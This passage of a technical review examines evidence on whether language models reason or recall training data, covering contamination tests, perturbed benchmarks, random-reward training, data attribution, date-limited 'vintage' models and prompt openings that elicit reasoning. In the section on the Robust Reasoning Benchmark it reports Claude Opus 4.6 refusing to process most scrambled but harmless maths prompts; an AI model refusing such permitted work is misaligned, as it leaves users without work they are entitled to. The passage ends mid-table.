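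The comparison with Llama matters because a model can guess some endings without having memorized them. Given the first 80% of each AIME 2025 question, Llama completed 10% of the questions exactly and Qwen completed 17%. The test can also miss memory of a paraphrase, since it only counts the original wording. A positive result doesn't show that the model relies on memory whenever it sees the full question. Qwen also did well on LiveMathBench and AIME 2025, so it had mathematical skill as well as stored answers.

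Comparing scores on old and new problems is simpler, but the new problems may be harder. Testing a second model that has seen neither set helps to check this. New problems also stop being new within months, as people post and discuss them. Unpublished research problems avoid this difficulty because nobody has written down an answer for the model to remember.

### Changing the names, numbers or rules

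Researchers can also alter a question so that the remembered answer is wrong. An early study, *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), gave GPT-4 familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules. One was addition in base 9, where 45 + 37 makes 83 instead of 82. GPT-4 did much worse than in base 10 but usually better than chance, which suggests that it relied partly on a general method and partly on habits tied to the common version.

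The best-known test of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024). They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Accuracy fell across the 25 models they tested, and they concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning. Adding a single irrelevant clause lowered accuracy more, by up to 65%.

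Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the models on problems with changed names and numbers. Only eight showed a statistically significant change in accuracy. With only 100 original problems, a score of 80% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so a small drop could easily be chance. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. Correcting for the larger numbers made the drop non-significant in four of the eight models.

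Długosz and colleagues then varied the worked examples in the prompt to find out why the eight models failed. One of them, phi-2, no longer did worse when it could write a short program and leave the calculation to a computer, so its difficulty was probably with arithmetic. Llama 3 8B often returned an empty answer when the examples followed a new format. Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B were the only models for which they found no explanation except patterns learned from training data. However, a drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. All 20 models were also small and are now old.

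Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* by scrambling the text of problems while keeping the mathematics the same. They took problems from AIME 2024 and 2025, a contest for strong American school students, and wrote them backwards, interleaved two problems or laid the letters out in a zigzag. In nearly every case the prompt explained how to undo the change. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because Claude refused to process most of the scrambled prompts. Two smaller open models lost around half of their accuracy.

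This shows that the best models don't depend on familiar formatting, but it is weak evidence of whether they remember the answers, because a model that unscrambles an AIME 2024 problem can still recall its solution. Failure is also ambiguous, because models process tokens rather than single letters and may be unable to unscramble the text.

Making a problem unsolvable is a better test of memory. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of change, at increasing strength, to the problems from *GSM-Symbolic*. The stronger models handled most changes of format and wording. They failed worst on questions with an impossible premise, where a good answer points out the mistake. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) also removes premises from some problems, and reports that frontier models lose accuracy on altered competition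 problems. A model that follows a template would answer an impossible question as if nothing were wrong, but so might a model that can reason if its post-training rewarded it for always giving a number.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) tested models on puzzles that could be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,023 for ten. Models trained to write a long chain of thought solved the small versions, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Putting the solution method in the prompt did not help. The researchers saw the collapse as a basic limit on the models' reasoning.

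Critics replied that some of the failures had nothing to do with reasoning. One of the other puzzles, which involves ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The models had also been asked for very long outputs, and *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) recounts the argument that they mostly ran out of tokens. If a model has to list all its moves so far at every step, solving the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks requires it to write 32,640 moves. The 2025 study used only the Tower of Hanoi because it has a solution at every size.

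*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) offers another explanation, that small random errors add up. The researchers gave the disks scrambled labels, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and asked for only the first part of the solution for ten disks. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, in the way their model of accumulating errors predicted. In a simplified version of that model, where each move has an independent 99.9% chance of being right, the chance of a perfect solution is 77% for eight disks and 36% for ten. For 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves, it is practically zero.

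This explanation seems better than the claim that the models had only memorised solutions, since memorisation alone would not explain correct sequences with scrambled labels. It still leaves the models with a real weakness, because someone who understands the puzzle can check the board and correct a slip, and a short computer program makes no slips.

Later models have solved far harder problems than the Apple puzzles. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) contrasts the collapse on those puzzles with the gold medals that reasoning models later won at the International Mathematical Olympiad and the famous open problem that an OpenAI model solved in May 2026. These results rule out a general inability to solve hard problems. But an olympiad proof requires a good idea and perhaps a few pages of argument, so these results do not directly test the weakness that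 the Tower of Hanoi exposed in carrying out a thousand simple steps without a mistake.

### Why random rewards improved mathematics scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but assigned the rewards at random instead of checking the final answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved substantially on MATH-500, while Llama models gained little or nothing. They suggested that the training brought out useful habits Qwen already had, such as writing Python code as part of its reasoning.

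Wu and colleagues thought that training with random rewards brought out memorised answers. They reproduced the gain in Qwen's score and found that its starting score had been too low. The test wrapped each question in a chat template, a set of markers that the base model had not learned to use. The base model did much better without the template, so most of the apparent gain came from learning the format. But random rewards still raised Qwen's score somewhat, and the completion test had shown that Qwen had memorised many of the questions.

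They then made problems that Qwen could not have seen. A program generated arithmetic expressions of 1 to 20 steps from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. Because the exact answers often had many decimals, Wu and colleagues gave partial credit. For a model's answer a and the true value b, the reward was essentially

r = 1 − ½ · min(|a − b|, 1) − ½ · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1).

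With correct rewards, Qwen improved steadily on 5-step and 10-step problems and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, and these gains faded on 10-step problems. Inverted rewards caused performance to collapse.

They also proposed a mechanism. The training method limits how far an update can move a token's probability, in this case to 20% above or below its old value. Random rewards push probabilities up and down equally often, but these limits can make the average push upward. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach, so only the lower limit can restrain it and its probability tends to rise. A token at 0.5 can reach both of its limits, 0.4 and 0.6, and the pushes roughly cancel. If Qwen already gives the tokens of a memorised answer high probabilities, random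 rewards will make that answer more likely still.

Results on the fresh problems are strong evidence that MATH-500 had misled people. But besides being unfamiliar, the fresh problems were also long calculations rather than competition problems, and they were rewarded with partial credit instead of all-or-nothing scores. Either difference could affect how much random rewards help.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for remembered answers inside the network. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after training with spurious rewards, and treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards. When they restored the original weights in part of layers 18 to 20, accuracy on the leaked questions fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on MinervaMath, but stayed at 70% on LiveMathBench. They concluded that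 these layers trigger the retrieval of stored answers.

In a further test, they weakened selected neurons in layer 19 only when a detector flagged a prompt as likely to involve leaked material. The detector flagged 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions and none of the 100 LiveMathBench questions. With this selective weakening, the model got 19 of the 128 MATH-500 questions wrong.

This is good evidence that some of Qwen's new successes depend on a mechanism that fresh problems don't use, but weaker evidence that the mechanism is memory, because the model may have learned to solve questions it previously got wrong. In the layer experiment, the untrained model also answered 78% of the leaked MATH-500 questions correctly, although they were in that group because it had earlier got them wrong. In the completion test by Wu and colleagues, Qwen could finish almost no MinervaMath questions after seeing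 60% of the text.

Yan and colleagues also found a small improvement on LiveMathBench, where they had no evidence of leaked answers. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attributed this to better formatting and to training bringing out abilities the model already had, an explanation closer to what Shao and colleagues had proposed.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found much larger gains on new problems. They generated arithmetic word problems and used correct or random rewards to train copies of OLMo 2, an earlier model in the Olmo family, saved at different stages of its development. Neither type of reward helped copies saved early in pretraining. For copies saved at the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 percentage points from a starting score of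 2.5%, while random rewards added 4.3 points. For copies saved shortly after midtraining began, random rewards added an average of 26.8 points to a starting score of 13.5%.

The eight runs behind that average varied widely. Four reached between 59% and 77.5% and account for most of the gain. Across 12 copies from midtraining, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points for only three copies. A study with few runs could easily miss the effect.

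In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematical problem and show the reasoning. The best of 32 runs improved from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. Neither the rewards nor the training questions contained any mathematics, so the improvement must have come from abilities already in the model. Mao and colleagues therefore propose using random rewards to test what a model is close to being able to do.

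Contamination is therefore not the whole explanation, although it may still account for much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500. A model couldn't have recalled specific answers to the new problems, but it could still have relied on familiar templates. The large gains from random rewards appeared just after OLMo 2 began training on the selected, task-focused data added in midtraining. Mao and colleagues accept that the change may be superficial. For example, the model may only have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

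### Tracing an answer back to documents

Data attribution starts from an answer and estimates which training documents made it more likely. A common method, the influence function, scores a document d for an answer q as

influence(d, q) ≈ ∇log p(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(d).

Each ∇ term is the direction to move the weights to make that text more probable, and H describes how sharply the training loss curves around the current weights. A document scores high if learning it more strongly would also make the answer more probable. For a large model, H is too big to compute exactly, so the scores are approximate.

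Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this method to two models and a sample of five million pretraining documents. For factual questions, the answer often appeared in the most influential documents, and different questions depended on different documents. For simple mathematical problems, the answer usually did not appear in the most influential documents. The same documents tended to influence the models' answers to many problems of one type, and they often showed how to solve such problems with a formula or code.

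This is some of the best evidence that models learn procedures from text rather than only storing answers. But the problems were simple, and the model could be learning a template from a document that helps with every problem of one type. A document can also influence a factual answer without stating the fact. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2025) found that this was often true of the documents with the most influence.

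Attribution requires the weights and the training data, and developers of the strongest models publish neither. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sets out what outsiders can still learn. They can use a closed model to show that some system can do a task, or to produce a solution that people then check. But the developer may change the model without notice. On one test of recognising prime numbers, results from the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60%. The harness, meaning the software around the model, may also be responsible for an answer that users credit to the model.

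Published weights solve these problems, but not the problem of telling whether an answer was memorized. Qwen's weights are public but its training data is not, so Wu and colleagues had to infer what the data contained from how the model completed half-finished questions. Michaelov and colleagues recommend models such as OLMo and Pythia, whose developers also publish the training data and copies of the model saved during training. Alternatively, researchers can train a model from scratch on text that lacks the relevant knowledge. Spiesberger and colleagues note that publishing the data may lead readers to conclude that OLMo is unusually contaminated, when it is only easier to inspect than most models.

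## Models trained without the relevant knowledge

Researchers can leave a body of knowledge out of a model's training data and then test the model on it, instead of searching existing data for the answers. If the model succeeds, it can't have recalled the answer, so the success must come from a more general ability, from help in the prompt or from a generous reading of the output.

The simplest way to leave knowledge out is to limit the training text by date. The term "vintage language model", from the AI researcher Owain Evans, describes a model trained only on text written before a chosen year. Finance researchers already used this method to test forecasts, because predicting the 2008 crash isn't a fair test for a model that has read about it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces Polish models limited to text from before 1918, lists several families of vintage models. One, ChronoGPT,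 has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024.

### The Hassabis test

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the most ambitious version of this test, which is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported the idea in February 2026. Hassabis would count success as artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities. Later that year, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reported that he expected AGI within two to three years.

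The training cutoff determines how much a model has left to discover. By 1911, Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and Hermann Minkowski had combined space and time in a single geometry. A model trained on text up to 1911 could start from all three ideas, while one trained on text up to 1900 would have to find them itself.

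Even with that head start, the test is hard. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) points out that Einstein had too few observations to extract the theory from data. He also couldn't deduce its basic assumptions, since deduction has to start from them, so he had to guess them. Zahavy accepts that a language model could work out the consequences of assumptions it was given, but argues that such models are structurally incapable of proposing them. A model that passed the test would refute him, but a failure would not prove him right, because almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

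*Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (2026) suggests artificial worlds with hidden laws as an alternative. Researchers could create as many of these worlds as they liked, whereas general relativity is a single case, and everyone who judges the answers already knows the theory.

### talkie and its modern twin

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, April 2026) presents talkie, a "vintage" model with 13 billion weights. The researchers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They also trained a twin on modern web text, using the same design and the same amount of computation. If talkie fails a test that its twin passes, the cause is probably its training data, whereas a failure by both may be due to their size or design.

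The twin scored higher on average on standard tests. On knowledge questions, its lead shrank by about half when Levine and colleagues removed the questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930. The two models did about equally well on core language understanding and working with numbers, so those skills, at this level, do not depend on having read the web or the tests posted there.

*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gave talkie the advantage instead. Its questions were based on texts from 1831 to 1930, and a model was marked right if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the alternatives. On questions that required filling in a missing phrase or sentence, talkie was right 39.5% of the time and its twin 18.2%. On questions of knowledge and inference, the figures were 44.0% and 34.1%. Each twin therefore does better on material close to its own training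 data, which suggests that familiarity accounts for a good part of an ordinary test score.

### Writing Python from examples

Levine and colleagues also gave vintage models and their modern counterparts HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises in Python. The vintage models were trained on text from before 1931, which contains no Python, so they had to learn the language from a few example functions in the prompt. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one attempt worked, a measure called pass@100.

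The vintage models did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with scale. The vintage models' correct programs were all either single lines, such as one that adds two inputs, or small changes to an example in the prompt.

Pass@100 is a generous measure because it requires only one success in 100 attempts. If a model has a 1% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The model doesn't have to identify the correct attempt, because the test does that.

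The most interesting success involved a cipher. The prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. If the letters are numbered from a = 0 to z = 25, the encoder turns letter x into

(x + 5) mod 26,

where "mod 26" means the remainder after dividing by 26. The letter c (2) becomes h (7), and x (23) becomes c, because 28 leaves a remainder of 2. talkie copied the encoder's line and changed one character, replacing the plus sign before the 5 with a minus sign. The result, (x − 5) mod 26, is a correct decoder.

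Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, and memory of the program is a very poor explanation. But the prompt supplied everything except the minus sign. The line of code had only three plus or minus signs, so a model that copied it and flipped one at random would be right a third of the time. Even if the model made the correct change in only one copy out of 100, it would have about a 63% chance of solving the problem within 100 attempts.

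Levine and colleagues do not report how many attempts contained the minus sign. If most did, chance would be a poor explanation. A better test would use an encoder that multiplies by 5 instead of adding 5. Flipping a sign would no longer help, because the decoder has to multiply by 21 (5 × 21 = 105, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 26). A model that regularly found the right multiplier for new ciphers would have learned something general about undoing an operation.

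### Machina Mirabilis

Michael Hla's project *Machina Mirabilis* came closer to the Hassabis test. Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion weights, on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, and tested whether it could arrive at later ideas in physics. He also made GPT-1905, a version with a later cutoff. According to the model card, its training text covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, but not special relativity or the photon.

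Some of GPT-1900's answers could be read as steps towards modern physics, but the model had help at several stages. It learned to follow instructions from responses written by modern language models, whose training data includes Einstein's work. Those responses can contain later ideas or ways of framing a problem even if they never mention relativity.

An AI judge also supplied the rewards in reinforcement learning. A judge that has learned the right theory can pass it on without stating it, by giving higher marks to answers that come closer to it. A mark on a five-point scale carries at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information, so a thousand marks could carry up to 2,300 bits, or 287 characters of text at 8 bits each. Real training transmits far less than this limit, but that may still be enough to convey a theory's central idea, which fits in a sentence.

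The prompts helped too, because they stated the contradiction that the model had to resolve. Historically, finding the contradiction was much of the work. In 1900, physics had many unexplained results, and nobody knew which of them would overturn the existing theory. Someone who writes a prompt saying that brighter light knocks more electrons out of a metal but doesn't make them faster, and then asks what this implies about light, has already done part of Einstein's work by picking out the result that matters.

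Finally, readers had to find the physics in vague phrases. If a model wrote that light "acts in separate portions", a modern reader would probably think of photons, but a reader in 1900 might not see a new theory. Asking the model for a prediction would reduce this problem. In Einstein's account of light, the energy of each portion is proportional to the light's frequency, which does not follow from a vague remark about portions.

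A later test by other researchers supports Hla's cautious conclusion. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-1900 grade-school science questions, most with four options. It got 23.9% right, about what guessing would achieve. The questions were in modern English, which may have put it at a disadvantage, but a model at this level probably did not reason its way to new physics.

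### Measuring what leaks in

All these experiments depend on the cutoff, but some later knowledge nearly always gets through. Although Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases, a version of talkie named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed some of his New Deal laws. The 13-billion-weight model also has some details about the Second World War and the United Nations. Such facts get in when a catalogue gives the wrong date for a document, or when a later editor adds an introduction or footnotes to an old book.

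Asking the model directly is not a reliable way to find leaks. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports talkie's answer that a second world war is unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". Yet talkie's weights contain details about the Second World War.

Luo and colleagues developed more systematic tests alongside their own vintage model, TypewriterLM, which they released in June 2026. It has 7.2 billion weights and learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They collected 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and first measured how surprising each model found them. If a model gives a description the probability p, its surprise is

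−log₂ p / (length of the description in bytes).

For talkie, average surprise rose from 1.14 bits per byte for events up to its cutoff to 1.61 for later ones. A byte is one character in plain English text, so the difference over a 60-character description comes to about 28 bits, which makes the description of a later event roughly 270 million times less probable. For Llama 3.1, a modern model whose training data probably covered nearly all the events, surprise stayed fairly flat across the decades.

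This suggests that the cutoffs mostly hold, but an average over hundreds of events can hide a few leaks. Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models about 1,744 of the events. A strict score required the right year and correct information that was not in the question, while a relaxed score did not require the year. The table gives results for the versions trained to answer questions.

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled, strict | Earlier events recalled, relaxed | Later events recalled, relaxed |
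|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 53.3% | 0.9% |

The low rates in the last column may understate leakage, because a model that recalls little of its training text will also fail to recall much of what leaked. TypewriterLM passed the relaxed test on only about a fifth of the events before its cutoff, even though its training text could easily have covered them. If leaked events were equally easy to recall, its 0.6% pass rate on later events would mean that about 3% of them had leaked. The same correction gives 1.7% for talkie. The true figures could be higher, because a model is less likely to recall an event from one stray document than from hundreds of books. They could also be lower, because a lucky guess can pass the relaxed test.

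Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks to their probable sources. The model correctly dated the founding of Czechoslovakia to 1918, a fact they found in a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*. An earlier version of the model described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which appears in the journal of the US House of Representatives. The library data gave the year each series began, 1882 for the first and 1789 for the second, so volumes from long after 1913 passed the filter.

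Post-training can introduce modern habits as well as modern facts. Levine and colleagues used etiquette manuals, cookbooks and other old reference works to teach talkie to answer questions, but they also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its replies. After this training, a smaller version of talkie wrote in the style of web listicles. Luo and colleagues set a stricter limit by post-training TypewriterLM only on responses whose words came from a pre-1913 source passage, apart from a few basic words such as "the". This limited the modern influence but did not remove it, because Claude wrote some of the questions.

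How much a leak matters depends on the test. A few facts about the New Deal don't help a model write Python, but a few pages from a later physics textbook could invalidate the Hassabis test.

### Can a model discover zero?

Researchers can also withhold a single idea from training instead of several decades of text. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained models on 10,000 sums such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zero was never one of the numbers in a sum or the answer, although the digit 0 appeared at the end of answers such as 10. They then tested the models on sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

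Zeng and colleagues' main models had 124 million weights, the same size as the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Some of these models learned English from web text before learning arithmetic. The researchers had removed documents with mathematical symbols from this text and replaced most numerals with words.

None of the models could handle zero, whether or not they had learned English first. They improved quickly once the training sums included some zeros. With 64 such sums among the 10,000, the model that had learned English got over 60% of the test right, and with 1,024 it got over 90%. A model that hadn't learned English needed about twice as many to reach the same accuracy. Zeng and colleagues estimated that learning English first reduced the number needed by 48.5% on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 56%.

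This is good evidence that learning English gave the models something they could use in arithmetic, even though the text contained no sums. The models may have connected the digit with words such as "nothing" or "zero", which the filter would not have removed, or they may have learned more general skills in handling sequences. Training another model on structured data that isn't language, such as music notation, could help to separate these possibilities.

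Zeng and colleagues also withheld each of the other digits in turn. Models did best with digits in the middle of the range and worst with 0 and 9. In base 8, where the highest digit is 7, they did worst with 0 and 7. The researchers suggest that a model treats an unfamiliar digit like its neighbours. This would work better for 5, which has neighbours on both sides, than for a digit at either end. If so, much of the difficulty with 0 comes from going beyond a familiar range rather than from the concept of zero.

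A check on two larger models makes the failure harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues used versions of Llama 3.2 and Pythia with about a billion weights. The original training data for these models already included text about zero under its usual symbol, so the researchers gave them new symbols for all the digits and signs and trained them on the same sums. These models also failed on zero, but that doesn't show that they lacked the concept. They may have learned it in their original training and only failed to connect it with the new symbol.

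### Why failures are hard to interpret

Vintage models fail many tests for reasons largely unrelated to general ability, such as errors in their training text, which software transcribes from scanned pages. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcription tools make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts.

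Test questions written in modern prose also favour modern models. Luo and colleagues took questions about everyday situations, such as cooking and fishing, and rewrote them in older prose. GPT-1900's accuracy rose from 32% to 36% and TypewriterLM's from 36% to 40%. Accuracy fell from 48% to 41% for the largest GPT-2 model and from 66% to 54% for Qwen3-4B, a much newer model. So part of the apparent gap in common sense came from how familiar the models were with the wording.

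The way a model has to answer can reverse a result. Training talkie to answer questions raised its recall of earlier events from 2.9% to 34.5% on the strict test by Luo and colleagues. But the same training lowered its score from 44.0% to 25.1% on the knowledge and inference questions from Underwood and colleagues, which are scored by comparing the probabilities of set answers.

Model size may matter most. A GPT-3 model of talkie's size was poor at three-digit addition, which the largest GPT-3 did well, so talkie's poor Python is weak evidence of what a much larger vintage model could do. Levine and colleagues hoped to release a GPT-3-level model in summer 2026, but it had not appeared by early December. They estimate that they could eventually collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model similar to the original ChatGPT. Even that would be less than Olmo 3 used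 for pretraining, and the supply of text from before 1931 is fixed. With present training methods, it may therefore be impossible to run the Hassabis test on a model as strong as today's best. Removing a narrow topic from modern text would leave far more to train on, but researchers would have to find every passage that reveals the topic.

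## Whether reinforcement learning creates reasoning or brings it out

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can more than double a model's score on hard mathematics problems without showing it any worked solutions. Researchers disagree about what this training adds. It may teach the model new ways to reason, or it may only make the model reason more often in ways it had already learned from the text in its earlier training.

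### What pass@k can show

The usual test is to give the base model many attempts at each problem and measure pass@k, as Levine and colleagues did for vintage models with k = 100. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A base model that solves a problem once in 50 tries scores 2% at k = 1 and about 92% at k = 128. If reinforcement learning then raises the score at k = 1 to 50%, the model has become more reliable at a problem it could already solve. A gain at k = 1 therefore need not be a new ability, and a gain that persists at large k is better evidence of one.

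Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k samples that contain no correct answer. With one correct sample in 50, the estimate for k = 10 is 20%, because a fifth of the possible sets of ten include that sample.

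Yang Yue and colleagues (2025) applied this test in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* They found that base models catch up with their trained versions when k is large, and concluded that reinforcement learning mainly makes models more efficient at finding solutions that were already available to them. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, saw the same pattern in Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems:

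| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 128 | 52.5% | 57.1% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

Some of the base model's late successes may not involve sound reasoning. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. The base model may also have seen some of the problems, which date from 2022 to 2025, during training. An earlier Qwen model had apparently seen some of the problems that Wu and colleagues tested it on.

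The test is even weaker when every attempt fails. One success shows that the base model could reach a solution, but no finite number of failures can prove that it couldn't, because a language model gives at least a tiny probability to every possible token, and so to every possible proof. If 1,024 attempts at a problem all fail, we can be 95% confident only that the chance of success on each attempt is below about 0.3%, which shows at most that a solution was out of practical reach.

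Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used the test in the direction where it gives strong evidence. They picked 29 grade-school problems that a small Qwen mathematics model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards, then sampled the base model 64 times on each. It solved all 29 at least once, and its average success rate on a single sample was 23.5%, so the problems were never far beyond its ability. The original marking used only one attempt per problem, in which the model always chose the most likely token.

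In another small Qwen model, much of the early gain came from learning the required answer format. The reward required the model to put its answer inside a particular tag. After a short training run, the share of responses with a valid tag rose from 9% to 53%, and the share both correct and tagged rose from 5% to 17.5%. When Du, Tang and colleagues scored answers with or without the tag, accuracy rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%, a difference that could easily be chance. A much longer run raised mathematical accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% in a separate evaluation. They describe this as a modest gain in genuine reasoning, but it was measured on single attempts, so training could also have brought out an ability the model already had.

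They also compared reinforcement learning with putting worked examples in the prompt. On the grade-school problems of GSM8K, examples raised the base model's score from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% that the trained model reached without them. On the harder MATH-500, examples raised the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, only about a third of the gain from training, which raised it to 61.4%.

### A two-token opening

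If a base model can reason but seldom does, a very small intervention might be enough to make it reason. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first two tokens of the model's response and let it generate the rest, without changing its weights.

They found these openings without using any correct answers. First they listed the 20 openings of one or two tokens that the model was most likely to produce on 30 practice problems. Then they sampled 16 responses to each problem after each opening, and chose the opening whose final answers agreed most often. For the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3, this opening was a full stop, which completes the last sentence of the prompt, then a blank line and "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, it was "Alright" and a comma.

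The table compares Olmo's accuracy on single attempts with that of a version its developers trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

| Test | Base model | Base model with the opening | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 45% | 86% | 61% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 42% | 78% | 75% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50% | 70% | 69% |
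| AMC 2023 (contest mathematics) | 31% | 60% | 66% |
| AIME 2024 (harder contest mathematics) | 12% | 23% | 35% |
| AIME 2025 (harder contest mathematics) | 12% | 23% | 30% |

"Okay" gives no information about how to solve a problem, and an opening doesn't have this effect just because it is unusual. Five random pairs of tokens gave between 27% and 42% accuracy on MATH-500. An automated search with access to the correct answers arrived at an explicit instruction to analyse the problem carefully, which gave only 67%. Responses got longer after "Okay", but some other openings made them even longer and left accuracy below the base model's.

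The MATH-500 scores over repeated attempts fit elicitation well. With 16 attempts at each problem, Olmo solved 94.0% without the opening and 95.4% with it. The opening hardly changed which problems Olmo could solve in 16 attempts, but it made success on any one attempt far more likely. On AIME 2024, however, the base model solved 52% of problems within 16 attempts, compared with 57% with the opening and 69% after reinforcement learning. The set has only 30 problems, so the difference is uncertain, but the training may have added something that the opening didn't.

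Wang and colleagues also ran their own reinforcement learning on the base models. The probability that Olmo would begin with the chosen opening rose from 0.14 to 0.65. Given the same preceding text, the trained and untrained models' predictions differed most for the first two tokens and were mostly similar after that.

They then let one model start a response and the other finish it. When the trained model wrote the opening and the base model continued, accuracy on MATH-500 was 77.7%, slightly above the trained model's 75.1% alone. When the base model wrote the opening and the trained model continued, accuracy was 43.7%, barely above the base model's 41.7% alone. The second result is weaker evidence than the first. The switch came two tokens after the first blank line, and most of the base model's responses didn't begin with a blank line, so many may have contained a wrong answer before the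 trained model took over.

None of the openings tested helped Llama 3.1 8B, which had also gained little from random rewards in the experiments by Shao and colleagues. The reinforcement learning in these comparisons was fairly limited. Olmo-3-7B-Think, which went through several stages of post-training, scores 96.5% on MATH-500, far higher than the score with the opening.

### Turning "chicken" into a cue for reasoning

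Developers added written-out reasoning to Olmo's midtraining text, and 83% of these synthetic examples begin with "Okay". Wang and colleagues suspected that the word had its effect because of what usually followed it. To test this, they trained the pre-midtraining model on three versions of the same 10 billion tokens. The first was the original text. The second replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout. The third made the same change and also replaced the label "Question:" with "Okay," in a collection of short questions and answers.

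| Opening word, after a blank line | Original text | "Okay" becomes "chicken" | "Question:" also becomes "Okay," |
|---|---|---|---|
| None supplied | 13.8% | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| "Okay" | 31.9% | 38.3% | 0.2% |
| "Chicken" | 2.4% | 37.2% | 40.1% |

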